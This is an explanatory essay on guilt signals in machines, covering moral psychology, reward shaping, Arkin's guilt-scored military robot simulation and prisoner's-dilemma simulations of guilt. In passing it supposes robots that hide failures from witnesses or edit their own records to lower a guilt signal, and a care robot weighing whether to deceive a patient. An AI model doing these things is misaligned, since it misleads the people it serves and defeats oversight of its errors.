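# Guilt as a learning signal for machines, and whether a machine can be punished

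## What guilt does, what a reward is, and what counts as punishment

A guilt signal is a variable that rises after a machine does something wrong and changes how the machine behaves later. Engineers have built such variables into robots, simulated agents and language models. They borrowed the word from human psychology, but the variable can be a single number, and the name does not imply that the machine feels anything. This work is part of machine ethics, the study of whether artificial systems can behave morally. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* says that an essential challenge for the field is finding good ways to represent emotions like guilt in computer models.

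Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut through a crowd and knocks somebody over. Should something inside the robot register that it did this, and should anyone do something to the robot? The first question is mostly for engineers, and the second is mostly for ethics and law. People easily confuse the two because guilt and punishment tend to follow the same events in human life.

### Guilt among the moral emotions

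In *The Moral Emotions*, the psychologist Haidt (2003) called an emotion moral when it relates to the interests of society, or at least of someone other than the person feeling it. Events that do not affect that person often trigger such emotions, which motivate actions that help others or uphold the social order. Both features vary in degree, so Haidt draws no sharp line between moral emotions and other emotions.

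Haidt sorts the moral emotions into four families. Contempt, anger and disgust are ways of condemning other people. Shame, embarrassment and guilt are about oneself. Compassion responds to suffering, and the last family, gratitude and elevation (the warm feeling of seeing somebody act well), responds to good deeds. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, the roboticist Arkin adopted the same list for machines, though guilt was the only one of these emotions in his military robot architecture.

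*When style meets strategy* repeats the usual distinction between guilt, which amounts to "I did something bad", and shame, which amounts to "I am a bad person". According to Haidt, guilt moves people to apologise, confess and make up for what they did, while shame moves them to hide or withdraw.

Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi (2009), in *Coping with shame and sense of guilt*, expressed the contrast in logic for artificial agents. An agent feels guilty if it believes that, one step before the present bad situation, it had another action that would have avoided it, and ashamed if it believes it had none. A program with a decent model of what its actions lead to could run this test. But these definitions make the two emotions nearly incompatible, since nobody can consistently hold both beliefs about the same act, and human guilt and shame are not so cleanly separated. *When style meets strategy*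 reports that recent work treats them as overlapping, and *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective on Guilt* collects evidence that shame, like guilt, can prompt apology and repair.

For a machine, the exact boundary probably matters less than the behaviour on either side of it. A variable is useful if it makes a robot go back and help, but hazardous if it makes the robot conceal a failure. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) defines shame for robots as the expectation of social punishment, such as ridicule or scorn. A robot with only that expectation would have as much reason to avoid witnesses as to avoid doing harm.

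### What guilt does in people

Ent and Baumeister (2016), in *The Functions of Guilt*, think anticipated guilt is especially useful because it can prevent harm. Someone who felt terrible after doing something learns to expect the same feeling if they do it again, and that expectation works as a warning.

In one experiment, participants rolled a die in private to decide whether another person would watch videos or proofread a passage from a statistics book. Participants who were highly prone to guilt reported rolls that assigned the videos more often than chance would predict, so some of them must have lied to the experimenter to spare the other person. Those less prone to guilt showed no such pattern. This result matters to a designer who hopes that guilt will make a machine more obedient, because here guilt made people less obedient.

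Guilt hurts, and the hurt draws a person's attention to the damage they did. Ent and Baumeister treat this mainly as feedback that leads the person to look back at what happened and draw a rule from it. In one study they cite, 40% of people who wrote about a time they felt guilty said they had learned a lesson, but only a little over 20% said they had changed their behaviour. *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* proposes that guilt first weakens a person's drive to act, then becomes a drive to make amends once there is a chance to do so.

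There is good evidence that guilt prompts repair even in small children. *The prosocial functions of early social emotions* (Vaish, 2018) reviews an experiment in which three-year-olds did more to put things right when they had caused harm than when somebody else had, or when the same outcome hurt nobody. In another experiment, researchers used the children's pupils to measure arousal, which fell when the children repaired damage they had caused but stayed high when somebody else repaired it. When the children had not caused the damage, it made no difference who repaired it. So guilt seems to go beyond ordinary concern for a victim by adding a wish to make amends oneself.

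In *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt*, Julle-Danière, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020) had 109 pairs of adults play a marble game, then told one player in each pair that their own poor performance had cut the shared prize from £20 to £15. When asked to divide the remaining fifteen coins, these players gave their partners about nine on average. That average is weak evidence by itself, because the rules prevented an even split and the experiment had no comparison group without a reason to feel guilty. Players who said they felt guiltier gave more, which is stronger evidence.

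Guilt also works as a signal to others. Vaish reports that five-year-olds gave more to a wrongdoer who showed remorse than to one who did not, even without an apology, while four-year-olds needed to hear the word "sorry". Julle-Danière and colleagues, however, found that players took more money from close friends who looked guilty. They advise caution about this effect, which disappeared when they removed ten extreme values.

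People can also get rid of guilt without repairing anything. They deny that they meant the harm, play down the damage or decide that the victim deserved it. According to *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, the wish to repair depends on people consciously recognising their responsibility. A machine could also avoid repair if it could lower its guilt signal by editing its own record of events.

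### How a learning agent uses reward

Many artificial versions of guilt rely on reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that maximises the total reward over time.

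The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, set out a standard method for learning to maximise it, called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of how much total reward will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

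Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error. It equals the reward received plus the agent's estimate of the best it can get from the new state s′, minus its previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this error the agent adds to its previous estimate.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for the short cut and 5 for the long way, and the task ends on arrival. If its estimates start at zero and α is 0.5, its estimate for the short cut rises to 5 after one trip and 7.5 after two, then approaches 10. Its estimate for the long way never gets above 5. Before long the robot takes the short cut every time, and the calculation doesn't include the people in the crowd.

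Haidt describes a perfectly selfish creature that behaves much like this. It would hold back from a wrong if it expected a penalty, but would feel no guilt over a harm that only it knew about. One difference between human guilt and an agent's reward is that people, as above, can often argue their guilt away. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent cannot change it at will.

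### Three places for a guilt signal

An engineer could put guilt into the delivery robot as a limit on what it may do. After a collision, the signal rises past some threshold and the robot can no longer take the route through the crowd, however high its reward. Arkin's military robot works roughly like this, losing the use of weapons as its guilt score rises. The main advantage of the limit is that it holds whether or not the robot has learned anything. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions to remove, and the robot has to recognise when the limit applies. Balkenius and colleagues criticise fixed rules for robots in general on similar grounds, and would prefer robots that acquire their own values by watching how others react.

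The signal can instead be a guilt term added to the agent's ordinary reward, which is negative after a harm. Engineers call this kind of addition reward shaping. Moerland and colleagues surveyed 52 papers on emotion in learning agents and report that every design they found that changed the reward did so by adding a term. With this design, the agent weighs guilt against what it gains from the harm. If the guilt term for knocking someone over is −4, the short cut still yields 6 against 5 for the long way, so the robot keeps knocking people over. If the term is −6, the short cut yields 4 and the robot changes route. But if that penalty of 6 arrives ten steps late and γ is 0.9, it counts for only about 2.1 when the robot chooses, and the robot takes the short cut again.

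A third option is to make guilt part of the agent's input. The agent then learns separate values for each action when the signal is high and when it is low. Moerland and colleagues give the example of Maggie, a social robot that learned separate values for its actions when its fear signal was on. Telling a language model in its prompt that it feels guilty gives it the same kind of input. However, input alone gives an agent no motive, so if stopping to help brings the delivery robot no reward, it will drive on even when it reads its guilt signal correctly.

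A penalty, by contrast, can teach the robot to avoid collisions, but the robot cannot learn to behave differently after a collision unless its state records that one has happened. A learning agent therefore needs both that information and a reason to act on it if it is to make amends, as Vaish's three-year-olds did.

Some robots display emotions that don't affect what the robots learn or do, and Moerland and colleagues list several such designs. These designs don't meet the definition of a guilt signal, though a convincing display might still reassure people who encounter the robot.

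### What counts as punishment

*Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, by Brown Coverdale and Wringe, gives the widely accepted definition of punishment, which goes back to H. L. A. Hart and two other philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s. Punishment is hard treatment that an appropriate authority inflicts on an offender in response to wrongdoing. It must be possible to say what the wrongdoing was without referring to the punishment. The authority must also intend the treatment to be a burden, which excludes taxes, since they cost people money but are not meant to burden them. Hart's version adds that someone other than the offender must administer the punishment, so a guilty conscience does not count.

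Many philosophers would add that punishment must express condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) gives the example of a parking ticket, which may deter people from parking badly without expressing society's disapproval of them. That makes the ticket a penalty rather than a punishment. Through a criminal sentence, society also tells the offender and everyone else that the act was wrong.

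Philosophers also disagree about whether punishment requires a real offender. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* quotes Susan Dimock's view that a penal system can victimise innocent people but cannot punish them, whereas Hart was willing to call such cases "sub-standard" punishment. If machines cannot commit offences, the same question arises about whether harsh treatment of a machine counts as punishment.

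Philosophers disagree even more about what punishment is for. Consequentialists, who judge a practice by its results, want it to reduce crime by deterring people, reforming offenders or making them unable to offend again. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve it, whether or not it does any good. Some of them think its main purpose is to communicate the condemnation that the crime deserves. Others add that the burden it imposes should educate offenders morally, helping them to see what they did, repent and make amends.

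These aims of punishment require very different things of the target. Incapacitation requires only that the target can be restrained, so it works on a bear as well as on a person. Deterrence requires a target that can foresee the penalty and change its behavior, and desert requires one that is responsible for what it did. Moral education requires one that can understand a reproach. The requirements for condemnation are less clear, because on some accounts it is addressed mainly to the community, in which case the target may not need to understand anything. A machine could easily meet the requirements for one of these aims but not another.

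Researchers who train machines use the word "punishment" loosely. The Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl* suggests thinking of low or negative rewards as "relative punishments". "Relative" is accurate because the agent's behaviour depends on one action scoring worse than another. If a task never ends and the discount factor γ is 0.9, adding 10 to every reward raises every estimate of future reward by 100. The agent's choices stay the same, even though a penalty of 6 has become a bonus of 4. Whether scoring worse could burden a machine depends partly on whether machines can suffer or have interests.

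Most low scores follow things that nobody would call an offence, such as losing a game or getting a sum wrong. Often the reward is itself the standard, so there is no separate wrong. Giving a low score doesn't condemn anybody either. On the communicative view, punishment should try to persuade offenders while leaving them free to remain unpersuaded. A training penalty, however, changes the system directly, whether or not anything in it has understood a reason to change.

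None of this rules out a training penalty being punishment. A company might lower a model's reward in response to a particular harm, intend the reduction as a burden, and announce that it expresses blame. That would meet much of the definition, but it would be punishment only if the model could commit an offence and a lower score were a burden to it.

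## A military robot that loses its weapons as its guilt score rises

Guilt limits what Ronald Arkin's military robot may do. Arkin and Patrick Ulam, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced the mechanism in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, gives a fuller account. The group ran its prototype only in simulation, using its own mission-planning software, MissionLab.

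The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the project was "a hard sell". He was surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room when he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting. The project included a survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Arkin (2009) wrote in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, that 49% of respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot and 59% thought sympathy would be, while 75% were against anger. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so these figures are weak evidence of what most people think.

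The project was based on Arkin's hypothesis that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers, partly because a robot doesn't have to shoot to save itself. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own survival, which they doubt a human soldier could easily do.

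The robot handles guilt only after a strike, in a component called the ethical adaptor. The adaptor relies on predictions from another component, the ethical governor, which can veto a strike before it happens.

### The veto before a strike

The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Its name comes from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. When the control software proposes to fire, the governor first checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. It then goes through a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks the strike if any applies. Even if none does, the governor allows the strike only if the rules of engagement require it.

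If they do, the governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. The acceptable level of harm depends on the target's military necessity, meaning how much its destruction matters to the mission. If every option would do too much damage, the robot holds its fire.

In one test, a simulated drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The control software in these tests proposed to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could restrain it. The governor matched the scene to a rule against attacking near cultural landmarks, which include cemeteries. It blocked the strike and passed the reason on to the human commander. Arkin's group modelled the scene on a real event from 2006, when the US military made the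 same decision and declined to bomb a Taliban gathering at a funeral.

The governor can approve strikes that might kill civilians. In another test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it approved the strike. This follows a common reading of the laws of war, under which civilian deaths, even foreseen ones, are excusable if they are unintended and proportionate to the military gain.

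This design depends on the robot being able to tell fighters from civilians. Arkin and colleagues assumed it could, but admitted in 2012 that existing technology could not do this in most situations.

### What sets off the guilt score

The governor works from predictions, so it can approve a strike that turns out much worse than predicted. In an interview with Weng, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin described this as moral luck, meaning that an agent can act within the rules and still do something terrible. He wanted the adaptor to make a repeat less likely.

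After every weapon release, the robot estimates the damage it actually did, using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It considers civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property. For each kind of damage i, the adaptor compares the observed amount d with the amount d̂ that the governor predicted. Guilt increases if the difference is greater than a threshold t:

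dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

Suppose the threshold for civilian casualties is zero and a strike causes four. The robot accrues guilt if the governor predicted three, but not if it predicted four.

The comparison also requires someone or something to count the dead. In the group's demonstration, ground forces found the bodies. If no friendly soldiers visit the site of a strike, the robot could easily miss casualties, and its guilt score would not rise.

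The score can also rise when operators or other friendly personnel criticise the robot's actions. The design gives the people harmed by those actions no way to submit criticism.

### From a questionnaire to a formula

To decide how much guilt to add, Arkin's group borrowed a model from two psychologists, Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck. It gives the probability P that a particular person will feel guilty in a particular situation:

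logit(P) = a(β − θ)

Here β is the situation's power to induce guilt, θ is the person's guilt threshold, and a is a weight for the situation. The logit is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. When β equals θ, the person has a 50% chance of feeling guilty. When β exceeds θ by 2 and a is 1, the chance is about 88%.

In the model, β is a weighted sum of components plus a constant τ. In the psychological version, the components are parts of a person's reaction, such as judging that they broke a norm, worrying about what they did and wanting to make up for it. Smits and De Boeck tested these components on 270 high school students, who rated how guilty they would feel in ten situations.

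Arkin and colleagues removed the logit, so that the formula gives an amount of guilt instead of a probability:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

They set θ for each robot at the start of a mission and take τ from the operator's input. They also replaced the components of β with measures of damage, weighted as follows:

| What the robot measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
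| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

The factor a now depends on the mission's importance. It is 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

The robot's formula retains little of the psychology. It still has a threshold and a weighted sum, but nothing in it corresponds to worrying about an act or wanting to make amends. The students' answers therefore do not support the weights in the table. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* calls Arkin's work daring but objects that human emotions are very complex, and this formula certainly captures little of that complexity.

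### A bombing worth 57.75 points

In the published demonstration, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two areas where it may attack. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission is of medium importance, and the maximum guilt score is 100.

In the first area, the robot bombs an enemy unit. The governor has predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two civilians, and the robot detects that the blast badly damaged a civilian building nearby. The adaptor calculates:

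Guilt = 0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

The threshold θ and the constant τ do not appear, so both were presumably zero. The first term is there because no friendly soldier was hurt. Zero times infinity is undefined, so working software would have to treat it as a special case.

The third term multiplies 50 by 1, even though two civilians died when the governor had predicted none. Arkin and colleagues explain that they count this as an underestimate of "a single magnitude", from none to a low level. But they also define this component as the number of casualties above what the target's importance allows. If no casualties were allowed, that number would be 2 and the score would be 95.25, almost the maximum. The designers of a real system would need to choose between these definitions, since the choice could decide whether the robot kept most of its weapons.

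With a score of 57.75, the robot loses its bombs. In the second area it has to use missiles, and again more civilians die than the governor predicted. The score reaches 100 and the adaptor switches off every weapon.

That second strike must have added at least 42.25. By the method of the first calculation, one unexpected death with no damage to buildings would add 38.25 and bring the total to 96. The robot would then still have been below the maximum, even though both of its strikes had unexpectedly killed civilians.

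### Why surprise counts for more than deaths

Now suppose the governor correctly predicts 20 civilian deaths, finds the target important enough to allow them, and approves the strike. Arkin's group does not work through this case, but under its weights, the deaths add 0.75 × 20 × 1 = 15 points on a mission of medium importance.

Even 15 may be too many, because the adaptor adds guilt only when the damage exceeds the prediction. Twenty correctly predicted deaths would add nothing by themselves. They would count for 15 only if something else about the strike, such as unexpected damage to a building, had already triggered the calculation.

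The next table applies the same weights to several outcomes, assuming the calculation has been triggered and θ and τ are zero. Only the figure 57.75 comes from the published demonstration.

| Outcome of the strike | Low importance | Medium importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unexpected civilian deaths and unexpected damage to a building | 77 | 57.75 | 38.5 |
| One unexpected civilian death | 51 | 38.25 | 25.5 |
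| Unexpected damage to a building | 25 | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| Twenty civilian deaths, foreseen and allowed | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The score mostly measures harm that the governor failed to predict. One unexpected death adds as much guilt as 51 expected ones, and unexpected damage to one building adds more guilt than 20 correctly predicted deaths.

There is a reasonable case for raising the robot's guilt score only when it causes harm it did not predict. Arkin and colleagues say that guilt should result only from unintentional effects, and they use the governor to limit how many foreseen deaths are acceptable. If 20 is too many, whoever set the governor's limits is at fault. But a wrong prediction is evidence that the robot's next prediction may also be wrong, and it makes sense to take the largest bombs away from a machine that cannot predict what they will hit.

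That is a good argument for a fault detector, but it's less convincing as an account of guilt. Arkin's group adopts Haidt's description of guilt as a response to breaking moral rules, particularly when this makes others suffer, and the 20 people suffer just as much if somebody predicted their deaths. A pilot who killed them in a strike that went exactly to plan might well feel guilty for life. The rule also assigns less guilt when the predicted harm is higher, so anyone who wants to keep the robot armed has an incentive to exaggerate the prediction.

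The discount for important missions is harder to defend. If the robot repeated the first strike with the same toll each time, it would lose all its weapons after the second strike on a mission of low or medium importance, but only after the third on a mission of high importance. The rationale is that the laws of war tolerate more incidental harm when more is at stake. But the two heaviest civilian components already exclude the harm that the target's importance allows, and the mission's importance then reduces the score again. If the score works mainly as a check on bad predictions, the discount also weakens that check on the missions where the governor is likely to approve the most force.

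The discount does not affect friendly casualties, since half of infinity is still infinity. If a single friendly casualty triggers the calculation, the robot's guilt score goes straight to the maximum on any mission, even if other soldiers are relying on the robot for protection at that moment.

### Losing weapons and getting them back

The adaptor groups weapons by how destructive they are and gives each group its own guilt threshold. The most destructive weapons have the lowest threshold, so the robot loses them first. At the maximum guilt score, it loses all its weapons but can stay in the field as a scout.

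During a mission, the robot's guilt score can only go up, unlike guilt in people. Vaish's three-year-olds calmed down once they had repaired the damage they caused, but Arkin's robot could guide medics to the people it injured and its score would stay the same. The advantage is that the robot can't argue its guilt away, as people often can. If it loses its bombs after an early mistake, ten careful strikes afterwards will not restore them.

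People can restore them, however, and in the demonstration an operator starts to override the adaptor. Arkin and colleagues would require two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, to separately authorise an override of the system's refusal to fire. The operator would first have to read and tick off an explanation of each rule that the strike might break. The system would then notify lawyers in the US military and international authorities. One person could stop a strike, with no explanation required.

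Arkin's group took the idea of an override from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who considers overriding the laws of war when catastrophe is imminent. The group warns that an override could lead to atrocities and suggests that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". It also holds that once soldiers override the robot, it stops being autonomous and becomes an extension of them, so they must accept all the responsibility. This was partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what autonomous military robots do.

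The override also has a technical flaw, because it reverses the governor's decision whichever way it went. Suppose an operator uses it to stop a strike that the governor has permitted. If the governor then withdraws permission while the override is still on, the published rule turns that refusal into permission to fire. A usable version would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's decision changed.

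The other way to restore the weapons is a review after the mission. The design includes a component that would examine what caused the guilt and might add new prohibitions to the governor's list. Arkin and colleagues had not yet built this component in 2012.

This gap is serious because nothing else in the design but the review could teach the robot anything. The prototype penalizes the robot, but the robot doesn't learn from the penalty as people, according to Ent and Baumeister, learn from feeling guilty. In the demonstration, the governor underestimates the harm from a bomb, the robot loses its bombs, and the governor then underestimates the harm from a missile.

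Arkin deliberately ruled out learning in the field. He told Weng that a robot that learned during a mission might begin to generalise about what counts as a target. Arkin and colleagues would therefore allow changes to the rules only between missions, and would explain each change to the operator before the robot went out again. That seems a sensible precaution, but it means the robot can only carry on with fewer weapons everywhere, rather than become more careful near apartment buildings, for example.

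### Better than no mechanism at all

Arkin's group chose the prototype's weights "arbitrarily", calls the numbers placeholders and does not recommend them for any real mission. The group suggests that simulation or reinforcement learning could supply better ones. In a footnote, it says it does not mean that the robot experiences guilt as a human might.

The demonstration therefore shows that the software works as designed. It doesn't show that the adaptor saves civilians, because the group did not compare the robot with an identical one without the adaptor. A weaker weapon could even do more harm in total if the robot had to fire it many times, but the group's hypothetical weapon data make this unlikely when missiles replace bombs. In those data, a 500-pound bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance but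 endangers them only within 20 feet. The robot might need about ten missiles to match the bomb's chance of destroying the convoy, but even ten would endanger only a tiny fraction of the area that the bomb does.

Arkin and colleagues defend the adaptor by arguing that a robot "willing and able to throw down one's arms" when events take an unexpected turn is better than one without any such mechanism. This is hard to dispute if both robots are armed, because a bad estimate makes the robot with the adaptor less dangerous and doesn't change the other.

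This comparison will not reassure someone who thinks neither robot should be armed. It is reasonable if armies will use autonomous weapons anyway, which Arkin's group considers inevitable, but less convincing if an artificial conscience makes commanders more willing to send the robots out. In Arkin's own survey, 69% of respondents thought robots would make it easier to start wars.

### What became of the design

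The military project ended around 2010. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers in his position hand in their work and "get little or no feedback". He said he did not know whether the Defense Department would use his work. He later told Weng that he had never intended the system to be deployed, though he hoped others would take up its core ideas.

Arkin's own group applied the adaptor to health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen patients' faces, and the loss of expression can damage their relationship with their caregiver. Arkin described to Weng a robot that would track the patient's shame and embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy. If shame rose or empathy fell too far, the robot would give subtle non-verbal cues, and it would step in more firmly if the two began shouting at each other. At the time, the group was testing the rules on people aged 50 or over, but not yet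 on patients. The variables in this version mostly represent what the people feel, rather than guilt for something the robot did.

The formula itself turned up again in a project that the US National Science Foundation funded. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, use it to calculate empathy:

Empathy = a(β − θ)

They planned to test this on robots that play games with children or help older people learn to sort their pills. The robot might have to decide whether to lose a game on purpose, or whether to deceive a frustrated patient about how the sorting was going. Different ethical theories can recommend different actions, and the robot's emotional values would help determine which recommendation it followed.

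Arkin has since returned to weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a way to score how ready a weapon is to act legally and ethically. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funded the work. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it barely complies with the law, and higher numbers mean it does better. Letters mark abilities beyond legal compliance, such as deliberately reducing harm to civilians. Testers would determine the score by running the weapon through many simulated variations of a mission, and the paper's example is the old scenario of the convoy, the hospital and the taxi. The paper mentions no guilt variable.

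## Simulated populations in which guilt costs points

Arkin's designers could decide to give their robot a guilt score, but in a population where agents copy whoever does best, guilt lasts only if the agents that have it do well enough to be copied. An agent that punishes itself after doing wrong loses points that other agents keep, so one might expect guilt to die out. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, using simulated agents with a guilt counter partly inspired by Arkin's.

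The online essay *Guilt* explains how self-punishment could benefit a person. In its hypothetical example, a lawyer named Mr. Dewey has an angel who punishes him for any swindle by more than the swindle is worth. He may not enjoy this, but clients who know about the angel can trust him, so he gets their business. If they didn't know, he would still face the punishment but wouldn't gain their business.

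### The prisoner's dilemma

The simulated agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, meaning to act selfishly. In the version Pereira and colleagues mostly use, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. The table shows what one player scores in a single round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
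|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get a point each. Cooperation can become worthwhile if the same pair plays many rounds and at least some players treat cooperative and selfish partners differently. The pairs in these simulations usually play ten rounds.

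### A counter, a threshold and two costs

Each agent has a threshold, G, and a counter, g, which starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever the agent defects. Once g reaches G, the agent can lower the counter by 1 by giving up γ points (the guilt cost). This loss represents an apology or self-punishment, and the partner receives none of the points. Most of the analysis compares agents that do this from their first defection onwards (G = 0) with agents that never do (G = ∞).

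Arkin's score could only rise during a mission, and the machine lost weapons as it rose. Here the agent can lower its counter by giving up points, and it is then free to defect again. Its strategy specifies separately whether it changes its behaviour after giving up the points.

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, added a second cost. An agent with non-social guilt pays γ whenever it defects, whatever its partner does. An agent with social guilt pays only if its partner has done nothing wrong or also pays for its own wrongs. To find out, it has to observe the partner, at an extra cost, γₛ. This gives six strategies:

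| Strategy | First round | Pays for defecting | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperates | Never defects | Cooperates |
| Pure defector | Defects | Never | Defects |
| Non-social reformer | Defects | Always | Cooperates |
| Non-social non-reformer | Defects | Always | Defects |
| Social reformer | Defects | Depends on partner | Cooperates if it paid, otherwise defects |
| Social non-reformer | Defects | Depends on partner | Defects |

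Strategies spread by imitation. An agent A compares its score, f_A, with the score of another agent B, and copies B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The parameter β sets how strongly scores influence copying, and it is 1 in the main simulations. At that value, an agent has about a 73% chance of copying another agent that scores one point higher, and a 50% chance of copying one with the same score.

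### How a pure defector exploits guilt

Suppose the guilt cost is 1.5 and a non-social reformer meets a pure defector. In the first round both defect and score nothing, and the reformer loses 1.5 points to guilt. It then cooperates for nine rounds while the defector keeps defecting, and loses a point each time. The reformer finishes on −10.5 and the defector on 18.

Two non-social reformers would have finished on 7.5 each, and two pure defectors on 0. A defector that enters a population of reformers scores 18 per match, while the reformers score 7.5 with each other, so they start to copy it. A reformer that enters a population of defectors scores −10.5 per match, while the defectors score 0 with each other, so hardly any of them copy it. Even if guilt deducted no points, reformers would score only 9 with each other, still less than the defector's 18. In the simulations by Pereira and colleagues,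 when guilt was non-social, pure defectors took over however many points it deducted.

Social guilt changes the first of these results. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points each round it observes its partner. A social reformer observes that the pure defector takes no guilt penalty for its wrongs, so it takes none either and keeps defecting. The defector scores 0, and the reformer loses 1 point over the match for observing. Two social reformers score 7.4 each, because each loses points once for observing and once for guilt, then cooperates. A defector that enters their population therefore does badly. These totals follow from the payoff formulas in Cimpeanu and colleagues' preprint. The table in the journal version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), mistakenly applies the observation penalty to non-social agents.

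An earlier simulation shows that an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without looking for remorse. In *Moral Guilt*, Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013) measured guilt as how much morally better the agent could have made the outcome by acting differently. They tried two moral standards. The economist John Harsanyi's standard adds up both players' points. Under the paper's payoffs, an agent using it should feel equally guilty for defecting against a cooperator or a defector, so a sufficiently guilt-averse agent would let a defector exploit it. The philosopher John Rawls's standard considers only the worse-off player. Under this standard, defecting against a defector produces no guilt, because cooperating would have left one player even worse off.

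### Why guilt must cost enough, but not too much

If guilt takes away too few points, agents can accept the loss and keep defecting, which Pereira and colleagues compare to pretending to feel guilty. Leaving aside the points deducted for observing, a non-reformer that meets a social reformer collects 18 points but loses γ points to guilt ten times. If γ is 0.5, the non-reformer finishes with 13 points, while two reformers that meet finish with 8.5 each, so pretending gives the higher score. If γ is 1.5, the non-reformer finishes with 3 and the two reformers with 7.5 each. The scores are equal when γ is 1, which is also the number of points an agent gives up when it cooperates.

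If guilt is too expensive, the reformers cannot earn back the payment in the rounds that remain. With c for the cost of cooperating, b for the benefit it gives the partner and Ω for the number of rounds, social guilt has the advantage over both pure defectors and non-reformers when

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

In the example, γ must be between 1 and 9. If agents tolerate several wrongs before losing points, the upper limit becomes (Ω − G − 1)(b − c), so the range narrows. With a threshold of 5, the upper limit falls from 9 to 4.

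But this formula compares only two strategies at a time. When all the strategies competed, social guilt was the most common only when γ was between roughly 1 and 1.5. Raising the benefit from 2 to 4 raised the upper limit to about 5. The formula and the simulations differ partly because the formula leaves out unconditional cooperators, which do slightly better than social reformers once γ exceeds 1 because they never lose points to guilt. The cooperators spread through a population of reformers, and then pure defectors exploit them.

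Defectors can also take over because agents with social guilt lose points by observing others. Among reformers, non-social guilt works just as well without this loss, so agents drift from social to non-social guilt. Pure defectors can then take over. If observing uses few enough points, social guilt can return, and the cycle repeats.

*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* first examines this competition in a well-mixed population, where every agent can meet every other. Social guilt survives there only if the cost of observing is low, and it does best when γ is close to the cost of cooperating. Non-social guilt does not survive. With 100 agents, a benefit of 2 and a guilt cost of 1.5, social reformers make up about 51% of the population in the long run if observing is free. Their share falls to 24% if observing costs 0.1 and to almost zero if it costs 0.5. Since reformers defect in their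 first round, about half of all moves are cooperative when observing is free and about a quarter when it costs 0.1.

Even a small observation cost greatly hinders social guilt. At a cost of 0.5, social guilt still has the advantage over pure defection by the pairwise test, but a lone social reformer loses so much by observing defectors that its strategy has almost no chance of spreading.

### Why clusters protect the cheaper kind of guilt

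Most people interact with a limited group, and many machines probably would too. The study therefore also puts its agents on networks, where each agent plays only with its neighbours and copies only from them.

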